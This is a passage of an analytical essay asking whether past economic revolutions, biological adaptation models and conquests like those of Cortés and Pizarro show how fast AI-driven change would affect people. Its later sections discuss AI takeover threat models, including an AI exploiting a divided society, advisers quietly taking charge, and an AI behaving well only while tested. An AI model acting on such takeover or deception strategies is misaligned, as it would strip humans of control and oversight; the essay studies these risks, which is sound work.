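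Family ties make it hard for the young to act as one side. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly observed that smart people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but that they don't see themselves as a team, and AIs might not either. Another commenter replied that the result could look much the same to us whether or not the AIs were united, unless many of them were robustly aligned. Young people also expect to be old one day, so they have a selfish reason to keep up the custom of sparing the old. An AI that expected newer systems to replace it might want a similar custom, but humans would benefit only if it covered them as well as obsolete AIs.

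All of this reassuring evidence comes from a world in which generations were fairly close in power. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people are about 1.8 times as rich as people their age were thirty years earlier. At fifty times that rate of growth, incomes would multiply several trillion times in thirty years. No human generations have lived together with a gap that large, so the good record of grandchildren is weak evidence about the fast future that Hanson himself predicts.

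## The farming and industrial revolutions as precedents

Hanson expects change to speed up more than fiftyfold because he reads economic history as showing at least two comparable jumps, one when people took up farming and one when they built industry. If he is right, those two jumps are the best available evidence of how another would affect the people alive at the time.

### Hanson's growth modes

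A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits a sequence of these modes to estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back to two million BC. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Bradford DeLong (1998), who derived them from population figures. Population is a rough measure of output because people lived near subsistence for most of history. Hanson's series has 54 data points, only two of them from before 10,000 BC.

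To join one mode to the next, he used the formula

*C* = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*),

where *x* and *y* are the outputs of the old and new modes and *a* sets how sharply one gives way to the other. If *a* is 1 the two simply add up, and if *a* is very large the economy switches at once to whichever is bigger. The best fit had a fairly sharp switch to farming (*a* = 2.4), which competed with foraging for land and labour, and a very gradual one to industry (*a* = 0.094), which helped farming along. Hanson put the growth of animal brains before foraging as a possible earlier mode, though brain size isn't a kind of output.

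| Mode | Fitted doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

Hanson's fitted curve is heading for one doubling of the world economy every 6.3 years, a pace the economy has never reached. On that curve, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode only in 2020. Growth at that point is midway between the rates of the two modes, or one doubling every 12.5 years, and is still accelerating. The actual economy took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Part of the gap may come from DeLong's data. DeLong multiplied growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for new kinds of goods, a choice he called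 somewhat arbitrary. That factor accounts for two of the roughly nine doublings that Hanson credits to industry.

In later writing Hanson usually starts from a doubling time of about 15 years, which makes industry about 60 times as fast as farming. If the next mode were 50 times faster again, the economy would double every 110 days and grow about tenfold each year. If it were 150 times faster, the economy would double about every five weeks and grow roughly a thousandfold each year. Hanson's own forecasts tend to be more extreme. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, written for IEEE Spectrum, he says that a speed-up of 60 to 250 times would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. Starting from 15 years, the same speed-up would give between three weeks and three months, so his range seems to start from the 6.3-year figure, which nobody has observed.

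Hanson tested the method by fitting his models only to data from before 1900 and projecting growth over the next hundred years. A simpler version that adds up four exponentials gave 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. The version in the table, which he prefers, gave 22-fold because it dated the start of the industrial mode about 40 years too late. He concluded that the models are better at estimating how fast growth will be in a new mode than when the mode will begin. The two versions' dates for the next mode range from 1963, which had already passed when he wrote, to 2162.

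In rich countries about two-thirds of income goes directly to wages, so he thinks that only something able to replace or greatly improve human labour could speed up the whole economy fiftyfold. He expects machine intelligence to do it. The argument is plausible, but it adds to the doubt about whether the economy would speed up that much without AI.

### Two transitions and poor data

Two transitions, or three counting brains, are very few to extrapolate from, and the older data are bad. A well-known 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer gives population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel reports that, as far as he could tell, these estimates all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. DeLong took his early population figures from Kremer, so Hanson's farming mode depends on them too. *How have global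 population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for the book *What We Owe the Future*, compares six datasets of past population and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work".

Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model without separate modes. In it, a bigger economy grows faster because it produces more ideas, and one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, the growth rate is

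*g* = *s* × *y*ᴮ,

where *y* is world product and *s* is a constant. If *B* were zero, growth would be ordinary exponential growth. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind the model, Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If the last doubling took 19 years, the next would take 13, then 9, then 6, and infinitely many doublings would fit into the next 41 years. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047 for this explosion.

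Output can't become infinite, so Roodman takes the result as a sign that the human economy is less stable than the steady growth of the last two centuries suggests. Output might shoot up, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse after the economy uses up something it depends on. He also reports that growth since 1990 has been slower than his model predicts, and that world product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier data. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a break with the past, as Hanson thinks it was.

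But Roodman also points out that Hanson's model, taken literally, implies that the industrial economy was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and was too small to notice. Hanson suggests a more sensible reading, in which a new mode of growth becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology.

Garfinkel thinks a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. In reply, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that much of the ancient data is probably worthless, but argued that this doesn't favour separate jumps. He said a model with three exponentials has more adjustable parameters and still fits badly after 1500, when the data get better.

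Other economists doubt that productivity grows exponentially. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that it rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1% by the time it reaches 200. Even so, Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that the yearly gains jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

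It seems safe to say that growth has sped up enormously at least once and could do so again. A specific multiple such as 50 or 150 is little more than an illustration.

Hanson also uses the growth record to argue that AI will be manageable. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him predicting a transition of roughly a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal alignment problems. The post objects that growth trends are the wrong kind of evidence. To find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, we would study the physics of the explosion, not past rates of economic change. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating rates of change. That may be true, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether tests would catch an AI that behaves well only while being tested.

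### What the revolutions did to the people in them

Nobody lived through all of either revolution. Hanson estimates that the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries. Farming also spread unevenly. While people at Abu Hureyra, in what is now Syria, were growing cereals, almost everyone else was still hunting and gathering, and *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* notes that foraging societies survived in large parts of the world until quite recently. Hanson observes that each switch took less time than the old economy needed to double. If the next switch follows that pattern, it will take less than 15 years, and most people alive at the start will see the end.

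Many early farmers seem to have been less healthy than the foragers before them. At many sites their skeletons are shorter, with more decayed teeth and more marks of anaemia and infection. Early farmers lived close to each other and to animals, which helps disease spread, and they often relied on a few starchy crops. The evidence varies between regions, and the marks of illness are hard to interpret because they take time to form in bone. A skeleton that has them may belong to someone strong enough to survive a disease that killed others quickly. Short stature and tooth decay are harder to explain this way.

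Despite this, farming populations grew far faster than foraging ones. An acre of crops feeds many more people than an acre of wild land, so farmers could outnumber foragers even if each farmer ate worse. Hanson measures early world product by how many people it could keep alive at subsistence, and on that measure farming was a huge success. A way of life can spread without being good for the people who live it, and it is reasonable to worry that AI could spread in the same way.

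We know much more about Britain's industrial revolution, which was slow by modern standards. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that productivity grew by 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) likewise describes a gradual acceleration rather than a sudden take-off.

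For a long time the average worker got little of the gain. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compares the standard estimates of output and pay. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% while the real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living, rose by 12%. The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by about a fifth and the average real wage didn't grow at all. Then the pattern reversed, and between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

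Allen named the lag after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the misery of English workers in the 1840s. In his account, the new machines increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Capital's share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth. The owners reinvested much of their profits, and once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages rose along with output. The average also hides big differences between workers. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), Allen describes how factories competed with people who spun and wove by hand at home, so that some workers gained while others lost.

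The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes this account. He thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's figures imply, which would make workers the main winners. Allen found Clark's estimates unconvincing. But *Unreal wages?*, a study of workers hired by the year, also suggests that the usual figures, which come from daily wage rates, understate what workers earned. Other researchers accept the lag but explain it differently. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute it to rapid population growth, and Crafts says that with so many more people competing for work, even slow wage growth may have been a good result. This explanation offers little reassurance about AI, because AI workers could multiply far faster than the British population did.

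### Why people came out ahead

Britain's workers eventually did well because the new economy still needed them. Hanson describes the general mechanism in *Economics Of The Singularity*. A machine that takes over a task lowers the pay of people who did it but raises the value of the tasks people still do. The car, for example, was bad for saddle makers but good for machinists and designers. So far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses, but Hanson says this needn't continue. If machines could do every task, wages would fall too low for most people to live on, and humans would have to live off property. He expects even a small holding to be enough, since it would grow about as fast as the economy.

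Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, finds it reassuring that societies eventually absorbed earlier upheavals through new norms and institutions. This history is a good reason not to treat every large disruption as the end of the world. But the people who built those institutions had decades or centuries to do it, and nobody could run a factory or an army without people. Farming and industry changed what people did and which people had power, but people remained the most capable agents. These precedents are therefore good evidence about fast change that leaves humans needed and more capable than anything else, but much weaker evidence about AI that could do without them.

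### Whether anyone has ever been in control

In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel argues that humanity has never, in a fairly strong sense, had control of its future. He is replying to a worry people often raise about AI, that humanity could lose this control. Over the past ten thousand years, he says, nobody decided that farming would replace foraging, that states would form, that slavery would become common or that disease would increase. Nobody chose the modern world either, or really understood it as it arrived. He thinks no generation can choose what comes later as long as groups compete hard with each other or customs drift at random.

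Garfinkel therefore suggests some more precise fears. One is that even the most powerful humans might come to have unusually little influence over their own lives. He compares this with the film *The Matrix*, whose characters may have no less say over the distant future than ancient foragers did, but far less over their own lives. Another is that future people will be unusually dissatisfied with their world. A third is that humanity may soon have a rare chance to take control, by coordinating well and making some decisions permanent, and may waste it. Garfinkel adds that wasting this chance would be bad only if the generation in charge would have chosen something better than what would happen anyway.

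All of these could happen even if every AI did roughly what its users wanted. Garfinkel's example is the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear weapons under international control, which failed because of politics, not the bomb's design. He isn't talking here about sudden extinction, where a failure of alignment would matter much more directly.

A commenter offered a stronger version of the worry about a wasted chance. Humanity may never have controlled its future, the commenter argued, but AI will soon take control one way or another, so this is the first and last opportunity to shape what follows. That would make AI unlike farming. Farmers who hated what farming had done to them couldn't easily go back, but their descendants could still invent vaccines and abolish slavery. If AI made such later corrections impossible, people would lose an ability they have always had, even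 though they never controlled where history was going.

Garfinkel also disagrees with the idea that changing values have driven most of history. He says that, to a significant degree, people's values changed because their technology and economy had changed. Farming, for example, didn't begin because people had become less egalitarian or more favorable to slavery. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. Another commenter replied that technology doesn't explain some differences well, such as why vegetarianism has for centuries been far more common in India than in China. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can matter and last a very long time, but he thinks technology matters more over thousands of years because it affects which kinds of society survive. He allows that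 drift could become more important if competition weakened.

This supports part of Hanson's case. If new technology regularly creates societies that nobody asked for, as farming did, then AI might do so too, and that risk is neither strange nor specific to machines. The precedent also means that teaching AI systems good values might not be enough, since farmers' values didn't protect them from what farming brought.

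Garfinkel still says that the outcome of AI could be much worse by our values than the farming revolution was by the values of foragers. He separates the question of whether we have less freedom to choose the future than our ancestors had from the question of whether the future we get will be worse. Foragers would probably have disliked a lot about life in a farming state, including its taxes, masters and diseases, but they would have found people there who raised children, told stories and buried their dead.

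## Models of change that outruns adaptation

If another jump as large as the rise of farming or industry would be dangerous simply because it is fast, the danger has little to do with machines and should appear wherever conditions change faster than living things or institutions can adapt. Biologists have worked out how fast conditions can change before a population of animals or plants fails to keep up. Sociologists and economists have studied similar problems in human societies.

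### A population chasing a moving target

Great tits in one well-studied Dutch population time their egg-laying to match the spring peak in caterpillars. Warmer springs shift that peak, and with it the best laying date. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) describes an estimate that even mild warming would shift the best date at close to the fastest rate the birds could keep up with.

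Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published the standard model of this problem in 1993, and Bridle, Polechová and Vines, in *Patterns of biodiversity and limits to adaptation in time and space*, give its main result. Suppose the best value of some trait moves by *k* each generation, and the population's average trails behind it by a lag *L*. Let *V* be the width of selection, which is large if being slightly wrong does little harm, and let *g* be the genetic variance, the inherited variation that selection can work on. Selection then moves the average toward the best value by *gL*/*V* per generation. A population that has just begun to fall behind moves slowly, so its lag grows, and as the lag grows it moves faster. The lag levels off when the two speeds match:

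*gL*/*V* = *k*, so *L* = *kV*/*g*.

A population can trail at this distance indefinitely if it can afford to. The lag lowers its growth rate by *L*²/2*V*, so if *r* is its growth rate with no lag, it shrinks once *L*²/2*V* is greater than *r*. This gives the critical rate of change, the speed above which the population can't adapt fast enough to survive:

*k*꜀ = *g*√(2*r*/*V*).

With *V* = 10, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.5, the critical rate is about 0.16. If the best value moves by 0.1 per generation, the lag settles at 2 and lowers the population's growth rate by 0.2, to 0.3. If the best value moves twice as fast, by 0.2, the lag approaches 4 and the reduction in growth rate approaches 0.8, four times as large, so the population ends up losing about a quarter of its members every generation.

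Because its lag builds up gradually, the doomed population can, with these numbers, keep growing for about 30 generations before it starts to shrink. Lynch, Gabriel and Wood (1991), in *Adaptive and demographic responses of plankton populations to environmental change*, worked through a similar case, in which a well-adapted population slowly falls behind, reaches a growth rate just below zero, and then declines to extinction. Coping well with the early part of an acceleration is therefore only weak evidence that a society can keep coping at the new speed.

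After a single sudden shock, by contrast, the target stays still, and a population that survives the first losses can recover. Kopp and Matuszewski point out that a population behind a target that never stops moving gets no chance to catch up. It dies out because even its best-adapted members are badly adapted. They also explain why mild selection can be more dangerous than strong selection. If *V* is 40 instead of 10, a given distance from the target does less harm, so the population falls much further behind before selection speeds up its adaptation. A target speed of 0.1, which the population can survive when *V* is 10, then drives it to extinction.

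Real species seem able to sustain only slow adaptation. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated almost 120,000 populations with characteristics typical of wild species, and kept their targets moving for up to 240,000 generations. Only about 5% survived. The survivors typically changed by 3% of a standard deviation (the usual spread of the trait among individuals) per generation, but they also had about twice the usual supply of new mutations, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 2%. Faster change does happen, but often with high mortality. Kopp and Matuszewski cite a drought in which the average beak size of Darwin's finches rose by 0.66 of a standard deviation while 85% of the birds died.

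We can't apply these percentages to people, who adapt mostly by learning. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) extends the model to individuals that adjust to their surroundings during their lives. If individuals can make four-fifths of the adjustment themselves, natural selection only has to supply the remaining fifth, and the population can tolerate change five times as fast. This assumes that flexibility has no drawbacks, which is rarely true.

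### When slowing down doesn't help

In the basic model, selection always gets stronger as the lag grows. *Ecological limits to evolutionary rescue* (Klausmeier, Osmond and colleagues, 2020) considers what happens if selection weakens again at large lags, as it may when birth rates are close to zero and can't fall much further. In one example, selection is strongest at a lag of 1. If the target moves faster than the population can adapt at that lag, the population falls further and further behind. Just before this happens, its growth rate is still 0.51, compared with 0.9 for a perfectly adapted population, so a count of its members would give little warning. Slowing the change afterwards may not save the population, because selection has become too weak to bring it back.

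Small populations can fail even earlier. *Failure of the fittest* (Hall, Forien and colleagues, 2026) compares the classic equations for asexual populations with simulations of individual organisms. In the long run, all members of an asexual population descend from its best-adapted members, and when change is fast, a finite population may have no members left at the best trait value. The population size needed to avoid this rises exponentially with the square of the speed of change. As a first approximation, with a typical mutation size of 0.05, raising the speed from 0.04 to 0.06 raises the necessary population from about 600 to about 1.8 million. Cultures aren't asexual, because they borrow from one another, but something similar may apply to them. That would support Hanson's worry that the modern world has too few distinct cultures for one of them to be well suited to whatever comes next.

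When the model is applied to a society, the target is the laws, skills and habits that would serve people best with current technology, and the lag is the distance between those and the ones people have. *g* is roughly how well the society learns, and *r* is its slack, such as spare wealth that can absorb mistakes. Nobody knows these quantities for any real society, so the model can't provide a speed limit for AI. But it suggests that slack is a poor defence against fast change, because the critical rate rises in proportion to *g* but only with the square root of *r*. If change became fifty times as fast, a society already at its limit would have to learn fifty times as well or have 2,500 times as much slack.

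These equations apply whatever makes the target move, which supports Hanson's case. However, they cover only the harm of being badly adapted. Unlike a warming spring that birds fail to keep up with, a more capable successor might have a use for the resources of those that fall behind, and any harm from its own aims would be additional.

### Speed and size in mass extinctions

The geological record offers a rough test of whether critical rates exist on a much larger scale. Rothman (2017), in *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system*, collected 31 disturbances of the carbon cycle from the past 542 million years and estimated how much carbon each added to the oceans and how long it took. About 23% of the carbon that enters the cycle normally ends up in rock as buried organic matter. If that burial stopped completely, this carbon would stay in circulation. Rothman took the resulting rate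 of build-up as the critical rate, since a faster build-up would need some unusual source of carbon. Four of the five great mass extinctions lie clearly above this rate, and nearly all the other events lie near or below it.

The worst of them, at the end of the Permian period 252 million years ago, reached 113% of the normal inflow of carbon. But four disturbances lie clearly above the line without a mass extinction. One of these, about 55 million years ago, reached 41% over a similar length of time and mainly killed single-celled creatures on the sea floor. One of the five great extinctions lies well below the line. Rothman suggests that methane may explain the cases above the line without a mass extinction, because it can produce the same change in the chemical record with less carbon. The events are few and the evidence is old, so the line is still a promising hypothesis with some awkward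 exceptions.

A limit on speed isn't enough to identify dangerous changes, since even a tiny change has an enormous rate if it happens in an instant. Rothman proposes that when a change is much faster than the system's response time, only its total size matters, and that the critical size is the critical rate multiplied by the response time. For the modern oceans, he estimates a response time of about 10,000 years and puts the critical size of a carbon addition at about 310 billion tonnes, plus or minus half. People had already added about 155 billion tonnes when he wrote, and he expected the total to approach or exceed the threshold by 2100. In 2019 he told MIT News that once the carbon cycle passes the threshold, "how we got there may not matter", because the Earth's own processes then take over.

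If societies behave similarly, extra speed does harm only up to a point. Suppose a country needs ten years to notice a problem, argue about it and pass a law that works. It could do this ten times during a transformation that took a century, but not even once during one that took two years, and cutting the two years to two months would make little further difference. The harm would then depend on how much had changed and whether people could still undo it.

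### Laws and customs that arrive late

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that in modern societies machines and other material things usually change first, and the customs and laws people need to live with them change later. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by the late nineteenth century, but the law still required an injured worker to prove that the employer was at fault. Most states didn't adopt compensation laws until after 1910, and for decades workers' families bore much of the cost.

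In that case the law did catch up, partly because the factories of 1910 still injured people in much the same ways as the factories of 1880. If the machinery had changed completely every few years, the legislators would have been in the same position as the great tits, with each new law suited to factories that no longer existed.

In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann observed that human reaction times and habits hardly change, so people had mostly used faster technology to do bigger things in the same time. Companies, states and wars had all grown. This had worked while there was room to expand, but he thought that nuclear weapons, and perhaps soon deliberate control of the climate, were using up that room. He also doubted that anyone could ban only the dangerous technologies, because useful and harmful ones depend on the same knowledge. "For progress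 there is no cure," he wrote, and he recommended patient day-to-day judgment. If he was right, faster technology is dangerous partly because a mistake can now affect the whole world, not just one region.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but people can't yet tell what harm it will do. Once they can tell, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct and keeping alternatives available.

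Faster spread makes Collingridge's dilemma harder to escape. Suppose a technology's main harm takes ten years to become visible. If the technology spreads steadily over 30 years, people discover the harm when the technology is a third of the way to full use. If it spreads in three years, they discover the harm seven years after everyone has come to rely on it. This applies as much to a food additive or a new kind of mortgage as to AI.

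Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, make a related argument about artificial general intelligence. Human societies have never agreed on what they want, they argue, and have survived this because conflicts unfolded slowly and often stayed local. AI would speed up decisions and tie economies and governments more tightly together, so old contradictions would become acute before institutions could respond. On this account AI brings no new conflict of values, so the danger is about as general as Hanson thinks. The paper also attributes AI systems' harmful strategies to human ones. If AI systems turned out to have aims that no human shares, having less time to respond would be only part of the problem.

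### Danger per year and danger per step

Speed can also protect people by shortening the time they spend in danger. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) distinguishes state risk, which accumulates with time spent in a condition, from step risk, which arises once in each transition to a new condition. Nuclear war is a state risk because every year in a world with nuclear arsenals brings some chance of it. Building the first AI that outperforms humans at everything would carry a step risk. Hurrying reduces state risk but does not necessarily reduce step risk. Bostrom gives the example of crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

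Suppose humanity has to take ten steps, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and also faces a state risk of 0.1% a year. If the steps take 100 years, the chance of surviving is

0.99¹⁰ × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

If they take only ten years, the chance rises to about 90%, because nearly all the state risk is gone. But if haste raises the risk of each step to 3%, the chance falls to 73%. Hurrying is worthwhile here as long as the risk of each step stays below about 1.9%, which is nearly double the original risk. With a state risk of only 0.01% a year, that limit falls to about 1.1%, so even a small increase in the risk of each step would cancel the benefit.

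Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell make the case for faster growth in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their model, new technology makes people richer but can also make the world more dangerous. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they become willing to give up more for safety. With good policy, risk rises at first and later falls, much as pollution has in some countries. Faster growth then shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology and brings the safe period sooner. They allow for exceptions if policy is bad enough or if acceleration itself adds to the risk.

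People who worry about AI usually think that acceleration adds to the risk. Suppose the danger per year is proportional to the *n*th power of the speed *v*. Covering a given amount of progress takes a time proportional to 1/*v*, so the total danger is proportional to *v*ⁿ⁻¹. For a pure state risk, *n* is 0 and going faster reduces the total danger. For steps that are equally dangerous at any speed, *n* is 1 and speed makes no difference. In the biological model, the harm from lag rises with the square of the speed, so *n* is 2 and going twice as fast doubles the total harm. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's case for speed is therefore strongest for dangers people already live with, such as nuclear weapons, and weakest for dangers that arise because people can't keep up.

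### Whose clock matters

Hanson's reply to Chalmers raises a difficulty for these models, because it implies that clock time is irrelevant and only the number of events people live through matters.

The biological model partly supports him. It measures the speed of change per generation, so if births, deaths, selection and environmental change all happen ten times as fast, each generation faces the same amount of change as before and the population does equally well. If everyone in a civilisation sped up together, they might notice nothing unusual. But Chevin and colleagues also calculated the critical rate per year, which is the relevant figure when species with different lifespans share an environment. Species with longer generations can generally tolerate less change per year. Pagel and colleagues think species are especially at risk if a generation takes more than about four years, and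 a human generation takes 25 or more.

Hanson's argument therefore works for fast minds living among other fast minds, but much less well for humans living beside them. A pregnancy takes nine months and a childhood about 18 years, however fast the economy grows. Legislators need time to read, argue, sleep and face elections. If change came fifty times as fast as it does now, a four-year term would see as much change as 200 years at today's pace.

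AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares responding to rapid change to stopping a car. A driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 12 metres before braking at 30 kilometres an hour, and 50 metres at 120. Even perfect brakes can't shorten that distance. Similarly, people need time to notice problems and choose a response, and if events move too fast to allow this, they lose any real influence over what happens. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* also argues from speed, and adds that change is particularly hard to steer when powerful parties want different things. It draws no conclusion about how likely a disaster is.

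AI Impacts lists several objections to the argument. Deliberate steering may never have mattered much to whether civilisation survived, which fits Garfinkel's view that nobody chose farming or the modern world. The argument also seems to apply to many technologies without indicating which are dangerous. And while AI may speed up dangers, it may also help people detect and respond to them faster.

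The possibility of faster responses is the most important of these objections, because people already live with systems much faster than they are. In May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss, largely within half an hour, before any committee could have met. Regulators later required trading in individual shares to pause automatically when prices move too far. People can write rules in advance for machines to apply at machine speed, and this can work well when they know roughly what might go wrong. For dangers that nobody has foreseen, people would also have to hand some of the judgment to AI systems, and would then depend on those systems doing what people want.

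### Whether understanding would keep up

In a 2018 discussion with Paul Christiano, the independent researcher Wei Dai feared that AI could corrupt human values even if it tried to do what its users wanted. He thought this risk was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI, and put each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within 20 "subjective years", which measure experience rather than calendar time.

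Christiano asked for the argument behind such a high figure and sketched one himself. People's values might be so sensitive to their surroundings that the change within a single generation could destroy perhaps half the value of the future. AI might also speed up the changes that cause value drift far more than it speeds up the understanding of how to prevent it. He gave this perhaps a 50% chance. People could then go through several generations' worth of change before anyone understood drift better than we do today.

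In the biological model's terms, the lag is *kV*/*g*, so a technology that speeds up change and learning by the same factor does not change the lag. If AI made change 50 times as fast and learning ten times as fast, the lag would grow fivefold and the loss it causes would grow 25-fold. A technology could therefore help people learn faster than ever and still leave them further behind.

Christiano had two doubts about the argument he had sketched. First, people who care about drift might be able to insulate their values from rapid change. In the extreme case, a person could live somewhere secluded and think at their own pace while AI systems looked after their interests, then take control of their resources when they were ready. Second, better understanding might not help much, since most people don't care whether their values drift. He guessed that work on drift was about a tenth as valuable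 as work on AI motivation, though he was happy to recommend that one person work on drift for every ten working on motivation. As far as Dai knew, nobody was working on drift.

Dai asked how Christiano could put the loss from drift at only about 2% if most people don't care about drift. Perhaps Christiano thought the real loss was much larger but mostly unavoidable, or perhaps he thought that drift nobody minds isn't a loss. Dai objected to treating the problem as only a matter of people's preferences about how their values change. People might have true values that they could be mistaken about, as mathematicians can be mistaken about a theorem, and then a society could drift into a serious error without anyone objecting.

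Christiano's secluded thinker is a good answer to the problem of human speed. Earlier generations didn't have this option, because an old person in a fast-changing society had no tireless and loyal agent to manage their affairs while they made up their mind. But the plan requires AI systems that are already aligned, and everyone else must respect the resources those systems guard. It also protects only the people who choose it, so it does little for a public that isn't interested.

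His 50% was a guess, and there is at least one reason to expect understanding to fall behind. AI can speed up research a great deal when results come back quickly, as in software and mathematics, but research on how people's values change often has to wait for people to live through the change. For example, it will take about 20 years to find out what becomes of children who grow up with AI companions, and the companions will have changed by then.

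## Conquest and displacement among humans

A society that adapts too slowly can suffer even if nobody wishes it harm. The people of Mexico and Peru in the early sixteenth century also faced armed strangers who wanted their gold, land and labour. The two sides had much the same brains and bodies, so conquest is a good test of how much harm a difference in capacity can do when neither side has an alien mind.

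### Mexico and Peru

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), a post for AI Impacts, that an AI could take over the world without first becoming more powerful than everyone else combined. Some people doubt this, and he answered them with the examples of three men who conquered a great deal with very little.

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés talked his way into the city, took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. His expedition was illegal, and when the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of the capital then rose against the Spaniards, who fought their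 way out at night with heavy losses.

The Spaniards took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and raised a rebellion from there. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so at least 98% of his army was local. He took Tenochtitlan a little over two years after landing, and Spain later broke its treaties with his allies. The figures are rough, and most of the written accounts are Spanish. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that these accounts present the conquest as a just war and treat the locals as exotic and childlike. The accounts are probably poor guides to how much of the war the Tlaxcalans planned and won themselves.

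Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had killed the previous emperor, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war. Pizarro invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a peaceful meeting, then killed his attendants and captured him. The Spaniards ruled through him for months, murdered him, and then ruled through other Incas. One of these, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital. The capture of the government was sudden, but Spain didn't control the whole region until 1572.

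Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His enemies had gunpowder and sometimes more cannons than he did, and no epidemic had weakened them. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, but he failed to take Aden that year and secured Hormuz only in 1515. He wanted harbours, which are much easier to hold than an empire, but he took several of them from richer and more populous states.

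Better weapons and ships explain part of this, but Kokotajlo doubts that they explain all of it, because 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the conquerors also had more experience of this kind of war. They knew when they could get away with breaking a promise, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, whereas Atahualpa had never dealt with anyone like Pizarro. An AI might get a similar advantage from intelligence instead of experience. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might also work through people, in a war between humans with AI advisers and humans without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge.

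One commenter objected that disease was the main cause of the American conquests. The commenter argued that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, even though many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs or Incas. Kokotajlo replied that disease hadn't helped Afonso, and that even a 90% loss of strength would make little difference. An invader who beat an empire 10,000 times his size after disease had removed 90% of its strength would still have beaten something 1,000 times his size.

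This treats strength as proportional to population, which seems wrong for a society whose rulers and generals are dying. But most of the deaths came after the conquests. After reading several histories, Kokotajlo said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion hadn't changed. Mexico and Peru are good evidence of what a small, capable force can do to a divided society in crisis, and weaker evidence about a healthy and united one, though an AI might be able to wait for a crisis or cause one.

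### The death toll in the Americas

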